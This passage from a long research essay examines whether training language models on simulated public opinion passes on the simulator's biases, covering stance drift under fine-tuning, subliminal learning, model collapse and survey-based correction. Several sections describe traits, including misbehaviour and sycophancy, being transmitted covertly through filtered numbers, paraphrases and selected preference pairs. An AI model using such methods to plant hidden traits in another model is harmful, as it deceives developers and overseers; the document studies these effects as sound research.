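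Part of this convergence could be an artefact of measurement. Smaller models choose less consistently, which makes their scores noisier, and noise lowers the correlation between any two sets of scores. Suppose the true preferences of any two models correlate at 0.9. If noise makes up half the variation in small models' scores but only 5% in large models' scores, the small models' measured correlation will be 0.45 and the large models' about 0.86. The models would seem to converge with scale even though their true preferences were equally similar at every size. But for a developer choosing among large models, the similarity matters more than its cause.

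Later studies mostly confirm that models have similar values. *Value Portrait* (2025) found similar value orientations across 44 models, with a few exceptions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that ten leading models had very similar values, while people's values varied. But the models' average values also correlated with those of 47 human participants, at 0.91 on a questionnaire and 0.99 in practical scenarios. Agreement among models isn't a problem if they also agree with the public, but these are broad values, such as security and benevolence, and people who share them still disagree about carbon taxes.

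*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) complicates the view that the errors come from pretraining. In the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, the models' expressed values clustered more tightly with successive releases. Alignment training tightened the clusters further and also shifted the values, in different directions for different models. It could therefore create differences between companies' models, even as it makes each model more uniform.

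More basically, a model may not have a single set of values to compare. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's context changes how it ranks countries, and then applied the same test to the kind of utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured. If context matters that much, two models could agree as chatbots and still differ when they simulate voters. Similar errors matter more for a simulated public than similar values, which make such errors more likely but don't guarantee them.

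Simulation errors differ in size and direction from model to model. In *FlockVote* (2025), most models gave the Democrats too many simulated votes in Georgia when the prompt contained no background on the election, but two gave more realistic results. Kang had two models simulate South Korea's 2025 presidential election. Qwen3 erred by 11.8 points toward the progressives, and EXAONE, a Korean model, erred by 17.2 points toward the conservatives. Averaging their results would have reduced the error to 2.7 points.

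This is the case for a panel of several simulators. If each of K models has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two correlate at ρ, the typical error of the average is

σ × √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/K )

A panel of models is useful to the extent that its members make different errors. If each model has a typical error of 10 points and the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the average of five models has an error of about 6 points. With a correlation of 0.8, the error is 9.2 points, and adding more models can't bring it below 8.9.

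Jang and colleagues give an example of both situations. They had six models play the participants in a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Before any discussion, the models' support for building ranged from 29% to 89%. The average was about 55%, close to the real figure of 57%, although the typical model was 17 points off.

The simulated participants then read arguments and debated in groups of six, each group played by one model. Afterwards the six models' results were much closer together, with support for building between 31% and 49% and a majority against it in every model. Support among the real participants had stayed at 59%, so the models' average was now about 18 points too low. A developer without the real result would probably have trusted the second set of answers more, because the models agreed.

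## What a model inherits from one round of training on simulated answers

A simulator's errors affect the trained model only if training passes them on. Researchers have studied how this happens when the training data is chat answers, biographies or lists of numbers, but not when it is the votes of simulated citizens, so their results apply to simulated publics only by analogy.

### When a model picks up its stances

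In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked when the opinions expressed in answers from small Llama and Qwen models changed during alignment training. At intervals, they tested each model with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers most, and quickly. When the smallest Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that a language model wrote, its answers became 15 points more supportive instead. These shifts match the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat are neutral and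 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive.

Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. GPT-3.5 wrote WildChat's answers and tended to avoid taking sides, so the result looks like one model's political tendencies carrying over to another through training. A stronger test would have used answers to the same WildChat prompts from people, or from a model that takes sides more often.

Supervised fine-tuning seems to matter as much in large commercial models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares finished Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and finds them very similar. The tests covered behaviors such as refusing harmful requests and cheating on programming tasks, but not political opinions. The researchers also warn that other companies' models may differ.

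Preference optimisation on two popular datasets changed the models' stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which fits most of their figures, though one method made answers on climate change 27 points more supportive. They attribute the small changes to the datasets, whose winning and losing answers usually differ in style and rarely in stance. To test this explanation, they had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then labelled either all the supporting answers or all the opposing ones as winners, and trained the smallest Llama model with three different methods.

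PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a separate model to score answers in line with the labels, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving far from its starting point. PPO barely changed the model's views on immigration. DPO (direct preference optimisation) has no scoring model and directly raises the probability of each winning answer over the losing one, compared with the starting model's probabilities. DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers won. When the opposed answers won, the model moved only partway towards opposition, which never became its main stance. SimPO (simple preference optimisation), the margin-based method that Yin and colleagues used in their loop, makes no comparison with the starting model. SimPO raised support by 15 points.

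So the same labels can change a model's politics a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the training method. The assembly experiment trained directly on vote shares, which is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to any of these methods. The rise in agreement from 73.2% to 90.6% is therefore unsurprising.

DPO's lopsided result is a problem for developers who hope to correct a model's lean by training it on a simulated public. If the result holds generally, votes that agree with the model's existing views will have more effect than votes that contradict them. The trained model would then end up closer to its old views than the simulated public was, even if the simulation was accurate.

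### Raising the share of synthetic data

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that Mazeika and colleagues trained, on mixtures in which its own output made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the examples.

Part of this experiment resembles silicon sampling. The human data were answers to international opinion surveys, and Llama answered the same value questions in the role of someone from an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture. Its answers differed significantly from the human ones, especially for the Arabic and Chinese cultures.

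Training on the mixtures made the model worse at tasks closely related to bias, such as detecting misogyny and homophobia. Even a small share of synthetic data lowered performance, and larger shares lowered it more. On less closely related tasks, such as detecting hate speech, the model generally improved when the share was 10% or 20%. Negative adjectives became more common at 20% and 50% in the stories it wrote about Arabic characters, but less common in those about Spanish characters.

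These results are about skills and stereotypes. Li and colleagues didn't report whether the trained model's own answers to the survey questions moved away from the public's, which matters most here. The total amount of training data also appears to have stayed the same, so a larger synthetic share meant fewer human answers, and that loss may have caused some of the damage.

The direction of an inherited bias can be hard to predict from the data. When the prompt didn't mention gender, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for most of the professions tested. Yet training on its own biographies made it better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. GPT-4o-mini, in contrast, recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men after training on 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini's earlier alignment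 training caused this.

They also tried three remedies: putting a warning about bias before synthetic examples, masking words that identify a group, and adding a penalty for differences between synthetic and real text. Each helped with some tasks, but none worked for all of them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Values can pass from one model to another through data that contain no opinions. In one experiment from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, the researchers trained teacher models on the opinions of particular groups and had them answer ordinary exam and mathematics questions. They then trained student models on those answers alone. The students' values moved toward their teachers' in every combination tested, even when the answers were just multiple-choice letters. The effect was strongest for teachers trained on religious groups' opinions and weakest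 in the smallest student model.

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything besides numbers, then trained a student model, initially a copy of the same model, on the rest. After training, the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Teachers with a general tendency to misbehave also passed that tendency on through numbers.

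Gisler and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary sentences. They told a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins, had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A second copy trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases named dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a copy given no favourite. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, for example by calling them "vicious bullies", the effect was almost as large, at 18.1 points. The results were similar for eagles, but the effect was small for wolves and elephants and not statistically significant for owls.

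If this happened with simulated citizens, a model could learn its simulator's preferences from answers that argue for the opposite. But paraphrasing is an unusual task. When the teacher had no favourite animal, training on thousands of insults to dolphins didn't make the student like dolphins less, so the student adopted little of the opinion in the text. Training on votes is meant to teach opinions, and the content of the votes could easily outweigh any hidden signal.

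Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose how a preference passes from teacher to student. An instruction to love cats shifts the numbers inside the teacher in a consistent direction. A student that learns to reproduce the teacher's output learns a similar shift, and if the student is a copy of the same model, that shift also produces a preference for cats. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote its lists, the student picked up almost none of the preference. A different model represents cats differently, which would explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student share a starting model.

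### From lists of numbers to votes

A vote contains much less information than a list of numbers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether choices alone could still pass on a trait. A neutral model wrote several lists of numbers for each prompt, and a judge, another copy of the same model told to love a particular animal, picked the winner. The researchers trained one student on these choices with DPO and another on the same choices reversed. On their scale of preference for the animal, the two students ended up 13.3 apart for cats and 13.2 for lions, but only 1.4 for pandas.

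In that version, the researchers used the judge's internal probabilities to determine its choices, selecting the list that the instruction to love the animal made most probable. When the judge instead chose between two lists by naming one, as a simulated citizen does, the effect disappeared or reversed. For all three animals, the student trained on the judge's choices usually showed a weaker preference for the animal than the student trained on the same choices reversed. Judges that had acquired their preference through training gave mixed results.

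The hidden signal can be mundane. In the number experiments in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each animal preference made the judge favour either larger or smaller numbers, and the students picked up the preference from that bias. The paper also notes that a judge can have a preference without passing it on.

### How robust the effect is

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. The effect vanished when they trained the whole model instead. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training, but in 12.9% without it, close to the 8.9% of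 an untrained copy.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this by tuning the speed of training separately for each method. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student with the smallest possible add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained in full. But full training also passed on the preference with far more data, and large add-ons did so when a penalty kept the changes small. The effect therefore also occurs without LoRA, and restricting how much a model can change during training seems to strengthen it.

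The assembly experiment's penalty on changes in how the model processes ordinary text is of this general kind, but Feng and colleagues didn't test that penalty, and it may not have the same effect.

More data also makes the trait more specific. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, tested this with 16 animals. The intended animal stood out from all the alternatives in two cases with 1,000 examples and in 14 with 40,000. A developer who checked for inherited traits in a small trial might miss ones that appear at full scale.

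Political opinions may be harder to pass on than simple preferences, such as a fondness for cats. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method failed to transmit the view that "AI is superior to humans" and transmitted even simple preferences in only one of the four models tested.

### When the simulator and the trained model are relatives

None of the subliminal learning experiments used a simulated public, so what follows for one is inference.

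The risk is probably greatest when a developer makes both models from one starting model and then gives the simulator extra training that changes its politics. The student in Cloud and colleagues' experiment acquired something its teacher had and it lacked, and the simulator and the trained model can differ in the same way. If the two are identical, as in Yin and colleagues' loop, the trained model already has the simulator's stance and can't acquire it. The personas' preferences might still pass to the trained model, but they would partly cancel because the personas disagree. The bigger worry in that case is that training fails to remove the old stance.

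The models in the assembly experiment, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, are less closely related. They differ in size, so they can't have started as the same model. That makes the strict form of subliminal learning less likely, but it doesn't rule out something similar. Dong and colleagues found that traits also passed from a larger Qwen model to a smaller one and, more weakly, between different companies' models.

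Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that Gemini 3 Flash, trained on the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 10,000 prompts, took on some of that model's odd habits, such as doubting that the year was really 2026. Flash didn't pick up these habits when it was trained on answers to the same prompts from other companies' models. Dropping the prompts whose answers mentioned dates had almost no effect on the doubts about the year, but replacing just those answers with another model's removed them. The two Geminis had different starting points, so the researchers count the transfer as evidence against a subliminal explanation, but a developer's model would have inherited the habit either way.

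A simulator from another company is therefore probably safer, but not completely safe. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a model with a hidden instruction selects pairs from an existing preference dataset. Training on the selected pairs made several different models more sycophantic.

Training on vote shares alone offers some protection, because the simulator's stance can reach the trained model only by changing votes. Two simulators that gave the same vote share on every question would produce identical training data. With six voters there are seven possible shares, which carry at most 2.8 bits of information per question, while a list of numbers can carry hundreds. Pipelines that train on written answers are more exposed, because two simulators can reach the same verdict in different words.

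### Separating the majority from the simulator's stance

The assembly experiment shows that a model trained on simulated votes picks up the majority's view. It also picks up the simulator's own stance if that stance has already shifted the votes. Nobody has measured whether the model picks up any other views of the simulator's that the votes don't reflect, for instance because training on votes about kayaks changes its views on taxes.

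For a question outside the training set, let t₀ be the trained model's support for a policy before training and t its support afterwards. With s and v again standing for the simulated citizens' support and the simulator's own, one can write

t − t₀ = a(s − t₀) + b(v − t₀)

where a measures movement toward the simulated public and b any additional movement toward the simulator's stance. Suppose the model starts at 80%, the simulated public is at 60% and the simulator is at 95%. If a is 0.8 and b is 0, the model ends at 64%. If b is 0.2, it ends at 67%. A gap that small means little on one question, so estimating b would take many questions on which the simulator and its citizens disagree.

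Even then, the pattern could have other causes, such as the two models' similar pretraining. A better experiment would set the simulator's stance deliberately. A researcher could train one copy of a model on left-wing essays and another on right-wing ones, then have both play the same personas and answer questions that real people have also answered. The researcher would then train fresh copies of the original model on different parts of the results.

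| Training data for each pair of copies | What it would mean if the pair ended up with different politics |
|---|---|
| All the votes from each simulator | The simulators' stances reach the trained models somehow |
| Only the votes on non-political questions | Stances pass through unrelated votes |
| Each simulator's written reasons, with the votes fixed to match a real survey | Stances pass through the wording, even when the majority is the same |

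The researcher would train another copy on the real people's votes as a baseline. Repeating the experiment with a trained model from another company would show how much the results depend on the models being related. The researcher should also test the trained models with open questions, not only A-or-B choices. Human answers already exist for many policies, including in the survey that Shor and colleagues used, so the experiment would mostly require computing time.

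## What happens over several generations of training

People who call simulated publics circular often assume that the bias would grow if the trained model became the next simulator. Researchers have tested this by training models on their own output for up to 20 generations, though apparently never with a simulated public. Bias grew in some experiments but not in others, and differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement.

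### Model collapse

Early work on these loops was about variety. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) repeatedly trained models on logic expressions written by earlier models, because a computer can check whether they are correct. The output stayed correct but became less varied, and fresh data slowed the decline without stopping it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues coined the term "model collapse" for this kind of decay, which they described in *Nature* in 2024. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) write that the models gradually lose information about the human data they are supposed to imitate, often with a loss of variety.

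A small example shows how variety can shrink through sampling alone. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 people's answers, two of which express a minority view. The model then gives that view 10% of the time, and two of its answers chosen at random differ 18% of the time. The next model learns only from 20 answers by the first. There is a 12% chance that none of them expresses the minority view, in which case no later generation can recover it. Otherwise its share will probably change, perhaps to 5% or 15%, and the next generation starts from the new figure. On average,

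chance that two answers differ after t generations = 18% × (1 − 1/20)^t

After ten generations this figure is 10.8%, and the minority view has more likely than not disappeared. With 1,000 answers per generation, the figure would still be 17.8%.

Sampling doesn't favor either political side. If many developers ran this loop for long enough, the minority view would take over completely in about 10% of the loops and vanish from the rest, so its average share would stay at 10%. This kind of collapse makes a simulated public more uniform, but a consistent shift to the left would need another cause.

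In the example above, each generation's answers replace the previous ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), a reply to the early warnings, argues that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the real data and adding the synthetic data to it. If the developer in the example keeps the 20 real answers and every later batch, and trains each model on all of them, the average chance that two answers differ is 17.5% after ten generations and never falls below about 17.4%. Each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so its sampling errors have less effect.

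*When Models Don't Collapse*, a theoretical paper, proves that accumulation can prevent collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the real data's share shrinks toward zero. Without some of those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast even if the original data stay in the training set.

Sampling is probably a minor problem for a loop built like the assembly. Each outcome collects about 410 votes across questions, and a model that pools them would lose only about 2% of its variety in ten generations. A model that learned each question separately from six votes would lose about a sixth of its variety every generation.

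Other steps can remove variety much faster. A simulator that always gives its most likely answer would eliminate the 10% view in one generation, however many answers the developer collected. Training can narrow the range of opinion even when the data come from real people. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) fine-tuned models on World Values Survey answers from 12 countries, and the best-performing model kept only half of the spread in people's answers. If that model became the next simulator, its simulated citizens would already disagree too little before the second generation began.

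### Political lean in news articles and tweets

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Bias Amplification* that political bias grew over successive generations of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They trained the first model on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. That model wrote 1,518 articles by continuing passages from the real ones, and they trained the next model on those. They repeated this for ten generations and used a separate classifier to label each article's politics.

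Unlike most current chatbots, GPT-2 leaned right before any of this training, when 46.8% of its articles were right-leaning. That share rose to 53.7% after the model trained on the balanced real articles and to 67.6% by the sixth synthetic generation, then levelled off. Centrist articles stayed at roughly 35%, so there must have been almost no left-leaning articles by then.

Some of this growth may come from how the model generated text. It always continued with the most likely words, which made the experiment easier to reproduce but can exaggerate a small lean, as also happens when personas give single answers. The text also became repetitive and was largely incoherent by the tenth generation, so it is unclear how well a classifier trained on real journalism could measure its political lean.

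Keeping real articles in the training data helped a lot. When Wang and colleagues kept a random 10% in every round, the right-leaning share was 41.9% in the tenth generation, lower than at the start. Keeping all the earlier data had nearly the same effect.

They report that the 10% remedy failed in another run, which began with only centrist articles. The centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. But all of the human articles in that run were centrist, so the model was moving closer to its human data, which is what a developer who wanted to match a real public would hope for. The run shows that a model will copy an unbalanced set of human texts, which is a different problem from a loop that drifts away from them.

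Wang and colleagues also argue that collapse and growing bias have separate causes. In the version of their paper published in December 2025, they describe statistical simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error. They also looked for GPT-2 neurons whose changes tracked each problem, and found 3,243 for bias and 1,033 for text quality, with 389 in both groups. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 of the model's 9,216 neurons on average, so the overlap suggests that the two problems are largely independent.

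Kovač and colleagues ran longer loops with larger models, of one to two billion parameters. They trained a fresh base model in each of 20 generations. After the first generation, the training data came from a growing pool of posts by people and earlier models. On one collection of tweets, quality and variety barely changed when models wrote a sixteenth of the new posts. Both fell more when the share was an eighth or a quarter, and the losses levelled off at half or more. Quality and variety fell less on some other datasets, including tweets by US senators.

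To test political lean, they mixed the senators' tweets in five proportions, from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. Llama-3.3-70B, which also simulated the citizens in the assembly experiment, judged the output. Loops that began with strongly partisan tweets, whether left or right, became more moderate. Moderately left-wing loops moved further left, and moderately right-wing ones became left-leaning.

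A single drift could produce all of these results. Suppose every loop moves toward the same point, 20 units left of neutral on a 100-unit scale. A loop that starts 80 units to either side of neutral becomes more moderate, one that starts 10 units to the left moves further left, and one that starts 10 units to the right eventually crosses to the left. The fresh base models could cause this drift, since each has a lean from its own pretraining. The drift would also fit the earlier simple model of the loop, in which the long-run bias doesn't depend on the starting bias.

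Kovač and colleagues also found that changes in one kind of text rarely affected another. When a model trained on a mixture of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, the properties of the training tweets mostly predicted how the tweets it generated changed. If this holds for politics, a drift in simulated votes might not carry over to a model's essays, so a developer would need to test both.

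### Gender gaps in biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tracked a different bias. They trained a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on 27,752 real biographies of people in 28 professions and had it write new ones for the next round of training. After each round, they had the model read real biographies and choose between two professions for each person. They compared the model's accuracy for men and women within each profession and combined the differences into one gap.

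After the model trained on the real biographies, the gap was 13.2 points and its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, was 42.1%. The table shows the results of four more rounds. In some runs each round continued from the previous model, and in others each round restarted from the same earlier model.

| Training text | Each round | Gap after one more round | Gap after four more | MMLU after four more |
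|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real biographies | Continues | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Model's continuations of real openings | Continues | 15.8 | 20.4 | 33.8% |
| Model's biographies, from three real examples | Continues | 16.4 | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| Model's continuations of real openings | Restarts | 17.5 | 18.3 | 39.3% |
| Model's biographies, from three real examples | Restarts | 16.4 | 19.7 | 39.4% |

Repeated training on real biographies (first row) lowered the exam score almost as much as training on the model's own continuations did. Much of that decline therefore comes from training only on biographies. But the gender gap widened only when the model trained on its own text.

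Proskurina and colleagues emphasise that the gap widened before general ability fell much. One round of training on continuations of real openings added nearly 3 points to the gap but lowered the exam score by only 0.2 points. A developer who monitored only general ability would have missed the change. The gap changed far more for some professions than on average. By the fifth round of that run, the model was 43 points less accurate for male nurses than for female nurses, compared with 9 points at the start.

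It is less clear that the gap keeps growing. With real openings and restarts, it jumped by more than 4 points in the first round and then moved between 14.2 and 18.3 without a clear trend. That looks more like a one-time effect of synthetic text than compounding. In the run with three real examples and no restarts, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell back almost to its starting value, while the exam score dropped to about the level of random guessing. The gap may have fallen because the model's output had become too incoherent to show as much bias.

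### Traits that researchers planted

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest set of experiments, reported in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious belief in luck or pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's shares, and trained each new model on the previous one's output. GPT-4o-mini scored each model on a 100-point scale for how strongly it showed the trait. A run counted as growth if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score rose at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

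When models trained on documents and each cycle restarted from the original model, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. In two cases, it grew with 30 documents per cycle but stayed level or faded with 50. Training on chat answers gave similar results. Belief in luck grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples but almost disappeared when they used 26. With more data, traits tended to persist without growing, in one case for 20 cycles.

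The rare cases of growth were also hard to repeat. Roe and colleagues reran some of the chat experiments that had shown growth, keeping the model with the planted trait but changing the random choices that followed. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also planted the trait afresh, it grew in one of 170. Growth also usually ruined the model, and one model replied with little except strings of emojis.

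DPO, which raises the probability of a winning answer over a losing one, was the exception. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as the winners and the original model's as the losers, and continued training the same model. Belief in luck grew reliably across many settings, as did a mystical, blissful tone. Misanthropy grew moderately, and a tendency to give reckless advice grew very little. The answers mostly stayed coherent, though their sentences became very short. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

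The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose two-thirds of simulated citizens prefer answer A to answer B in every generation, and the model is at first equally likely to give either. DPO measures change relative to the model at the start of each round. With the scaling constant β set to 1, the model best fits a two-thirds preference by doubling the odds of A from their value at the start of the round.

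- If every round restarts from the original model, the odds double from the same starting point, and A's share is 67% each time.
- If every round continues from the last, the odds keep doubling, and A's share goes from 67% to 80%, 89% and 94%.

A smaller β makes each step larger. The assembly's training method doesn't have this problem because its target is the vote share itself, which is 67% in every round, regardless of the starting point.

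Continued training isn't enough to cause growth without such a push. Roe and colleagues also trained one model on its own documents without restarting, and found no growth. The earlier theoretical paper *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* compares repeated training with the evolution of human culture. Roe and colleagues summarise its main result as a proof that a model's existing biases grow in such loops. Its supporting experiment also used DPO, and the bias was a preference for a certain length of answer.

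### Why the results differ

Model size probably isn't the main explanation. The models that Roe and colleagues trained on documents had 1 to 32 billion parameters, so the smallest were about as large as those in the tweet experiments. The amount of data doesn't explain much either. Proskurina and colleagues used thousands of biographies per round and found a widening gap, while more data made the planted traits steadier.

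A more important difference is where the bias came from. Belief in luck was not in the original models, so restarting from them removed it, and only the new training data could bring it back. GPT-2's tendency to write right-leaning articles and the stereotypes about nurses were in the models before the loops began, and a restart brings biases like these back every time. A simulator's political stance is usually in the original model too.

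Restarting therefore protects against runaway growth but keeps some of the original model's lean. Suppose a model starts 30 points from the public, its simulated public is perfectly accurate, and each round of training covers 80% of the distance to the target. If every round restarts from the original model, the result is always 6 points off. If each round continues from the previous model, the error is 6 points after the first round, 1.2 after the second and about 0.2 after the third.

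The measures differ as well. The right-leaning share of GPT-2's articles rose by 14 points, and the largest rise in the gender gap was about 7 points. Neither would have counted as growth under the 15-point rule for planted traits, although the scales aren't directly comparable. A slow political drift that would matter to a developer could also go undetected under that rule. The choice of measure can even determine whether bias appears to grow or shrink. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated loops in which a model's behaviour affects which users supply its next training data. In these simulations, "preference bias" increased while "disparate bias" decreased.

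### When people's views move too

These experiments treat human opinion as fixed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that it also changes, through a feedback loop: models learn people's beliefs and repeat them, people become more confident in those beliefs after hearing them from a model, and the next model learns from these more confident people. The paper predicts that a population in this loop will eventually settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge.

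In their mathematical model, people collect evidence about an unknown quantity and tell a language model what they have concluded. The model combines the reports and announces the result. Someone who treats the announcement as independent evidence counts her own earlier opinion twice, and the language model then learns from her inflated confidence. The group locks in on a wrong answer if

number of people × model's trust in each person × each person's trust in the model > 1

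A trust of 1 means treating a reported belief as equally reliable to one's own. For 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. But the result assumes that people never notice the double counting, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows.

They also ran a simulation that resembles a simulated public more closely than anything else in this literature. GPT-4.1 nano played 100 people with different opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy played a trusted authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the people then updated their views. On all four topics, opinions ended up clustered near one end of the scale. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, views that began in two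 camps were almost identical after 200 rounds.

The models were not trained, so the bunching came entirely from their prompts. The prompts also specified how much the simulated people should trust the authority, and the earlier comparisons with real respondents showed that simulated people can overreact to their prompts. Real people would probably converge more slowly, if at all.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues examined a year of WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. That variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. An analysis that followed heavy users individually gave similar results, but only two of its six measures were statistically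 significant. Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence because another change at the same time could have caused the drops.

Lock-in would make a simulated public harder to test. Suppose 55% of the public supports a policy, the trained model supports it 70% of the time, and years of talking to such models raise public support to 60%. The gap would narrow from 15 points to 10 without any improvement in the model. The model would look more accurate when compared with a new survey, and the developer would need older surveys, or responses from people who rarely use AI, to see that public opinion had moved toward the model.

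Real data could still prevent the worst outcome. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which users pick their favourites from a model's outputs, the model trains on those picks, and the users' tastes drift toward its outputs. If the model trains only on the picks, an output with a large enough early lead takes over completely. If each round also includes a large enough share of fixed reference data, the loop reaches the same end state wherever it starts. But that end state depends on which data the developer chose, so it needn't match the public.

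When the public is simulated, the trained model plays the citizens in the next round. Any effect of its stance on its personas would therefore appear at once, whereas real users' tastes would take time to drift.

### How close the experiments come to a simulated public

Each of these experiments tests only part of the loop in which a model simulates a population, a model is trained on the resulting votes, and the trained model then simulates the population again.

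| Experiment | What passes to the next generation or round | Result | What a simulated public would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 | News articles | Right-leaning share rose, then levelled off | Personas, votes and alignment training |
| Kovač and colleagues | Social media posts, mixed with human ones | Lean grew, shrank or reversed | Personas and votes |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Biographies | Gender gap widened in most runs | Questions of opinion |
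| Roe and colleagues | Documents, chat answers or preferences | Traits mostly persisted or faded, but grew under continued DPO | Citizens who disagree with one another |
| Qiu and colleagues | Opinions in a prompt | Opinions bunched near one extreme | Training |

The missing parts could change the results in either direction. When GPT-2 writes the next generation's articles, its own bias enters the text directly. Personas weaken the link between the model's bias and the text, and if the pull stays well below 1, as in the South Korean results, the original bias should fade over the generations. But errors in how the simulator portrays particular groups could remain.

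The training method may matter as much as the simulator. A loop that targets vote shares, as the assembly does, seems more likely to settle into a lasting error and a narrower range of opinion than to become steadily more extreme. A developer who instead had personas choose between written answers, and repeatedly applied DPO to the same model, would have good reason to expect the majority's preferences to grow stronger with every generation, even if the first simulated public had been accurate.

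## Correcting simulations with held-out survey data

Mixing real answers into the training data can keep a loop from drifting, but it doesn't measure how wrong the simulated answers are. A developer with both real and simulated answers to a question can measure the error and subtract it. This works well for questions that people have answered, but it is much harder for the thousands of unanswered comparisons that made simulation attractive.

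### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine a few trustworthy measurements with many cheap predictions. For a poll, the developer simulates a large public, surveys a small random sample of real people, and also simulates each person in that sample. Then

corrected support = F_all + (H − F_sample)

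Here F_all is support in the whole simulated public, H is support among the real respondents, and F_sample is support among their simulated twins, the personas with the same characteristics.

Suppose 62% of a very large simulated public favours a carbon tax. Support is 50% among 400 real respondents and 61% among their simulated twins. The simulation therefore overstates support by 11 points among the people the developer can check, and the corrected figure is 62 + (50 − 61) = 51%.

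The method doesn't assume that the model is accurate, because the 11-point error drops out whether it comes from the simulator's own stance, the instructions about party or anything else that affects both simulated figures. It assumes that the respondents and the personas come from the same population, and that the simulator hasn't already learned from these respondents' answers. The idea is older than language models. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians know this formula as the difference estimator.

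A correction adds noise because the developer estimates the gap between real and simulated answers from only 400 people. The 400 real answers alone have a standard error of 2.5 points. If real and simulated answers correlate at 0.4 across people, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the developer would get a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring the simulation.

A tuned version avoids this by giving the simulation a weight, w:

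corrected support = H + w × (F_all − F_sample)

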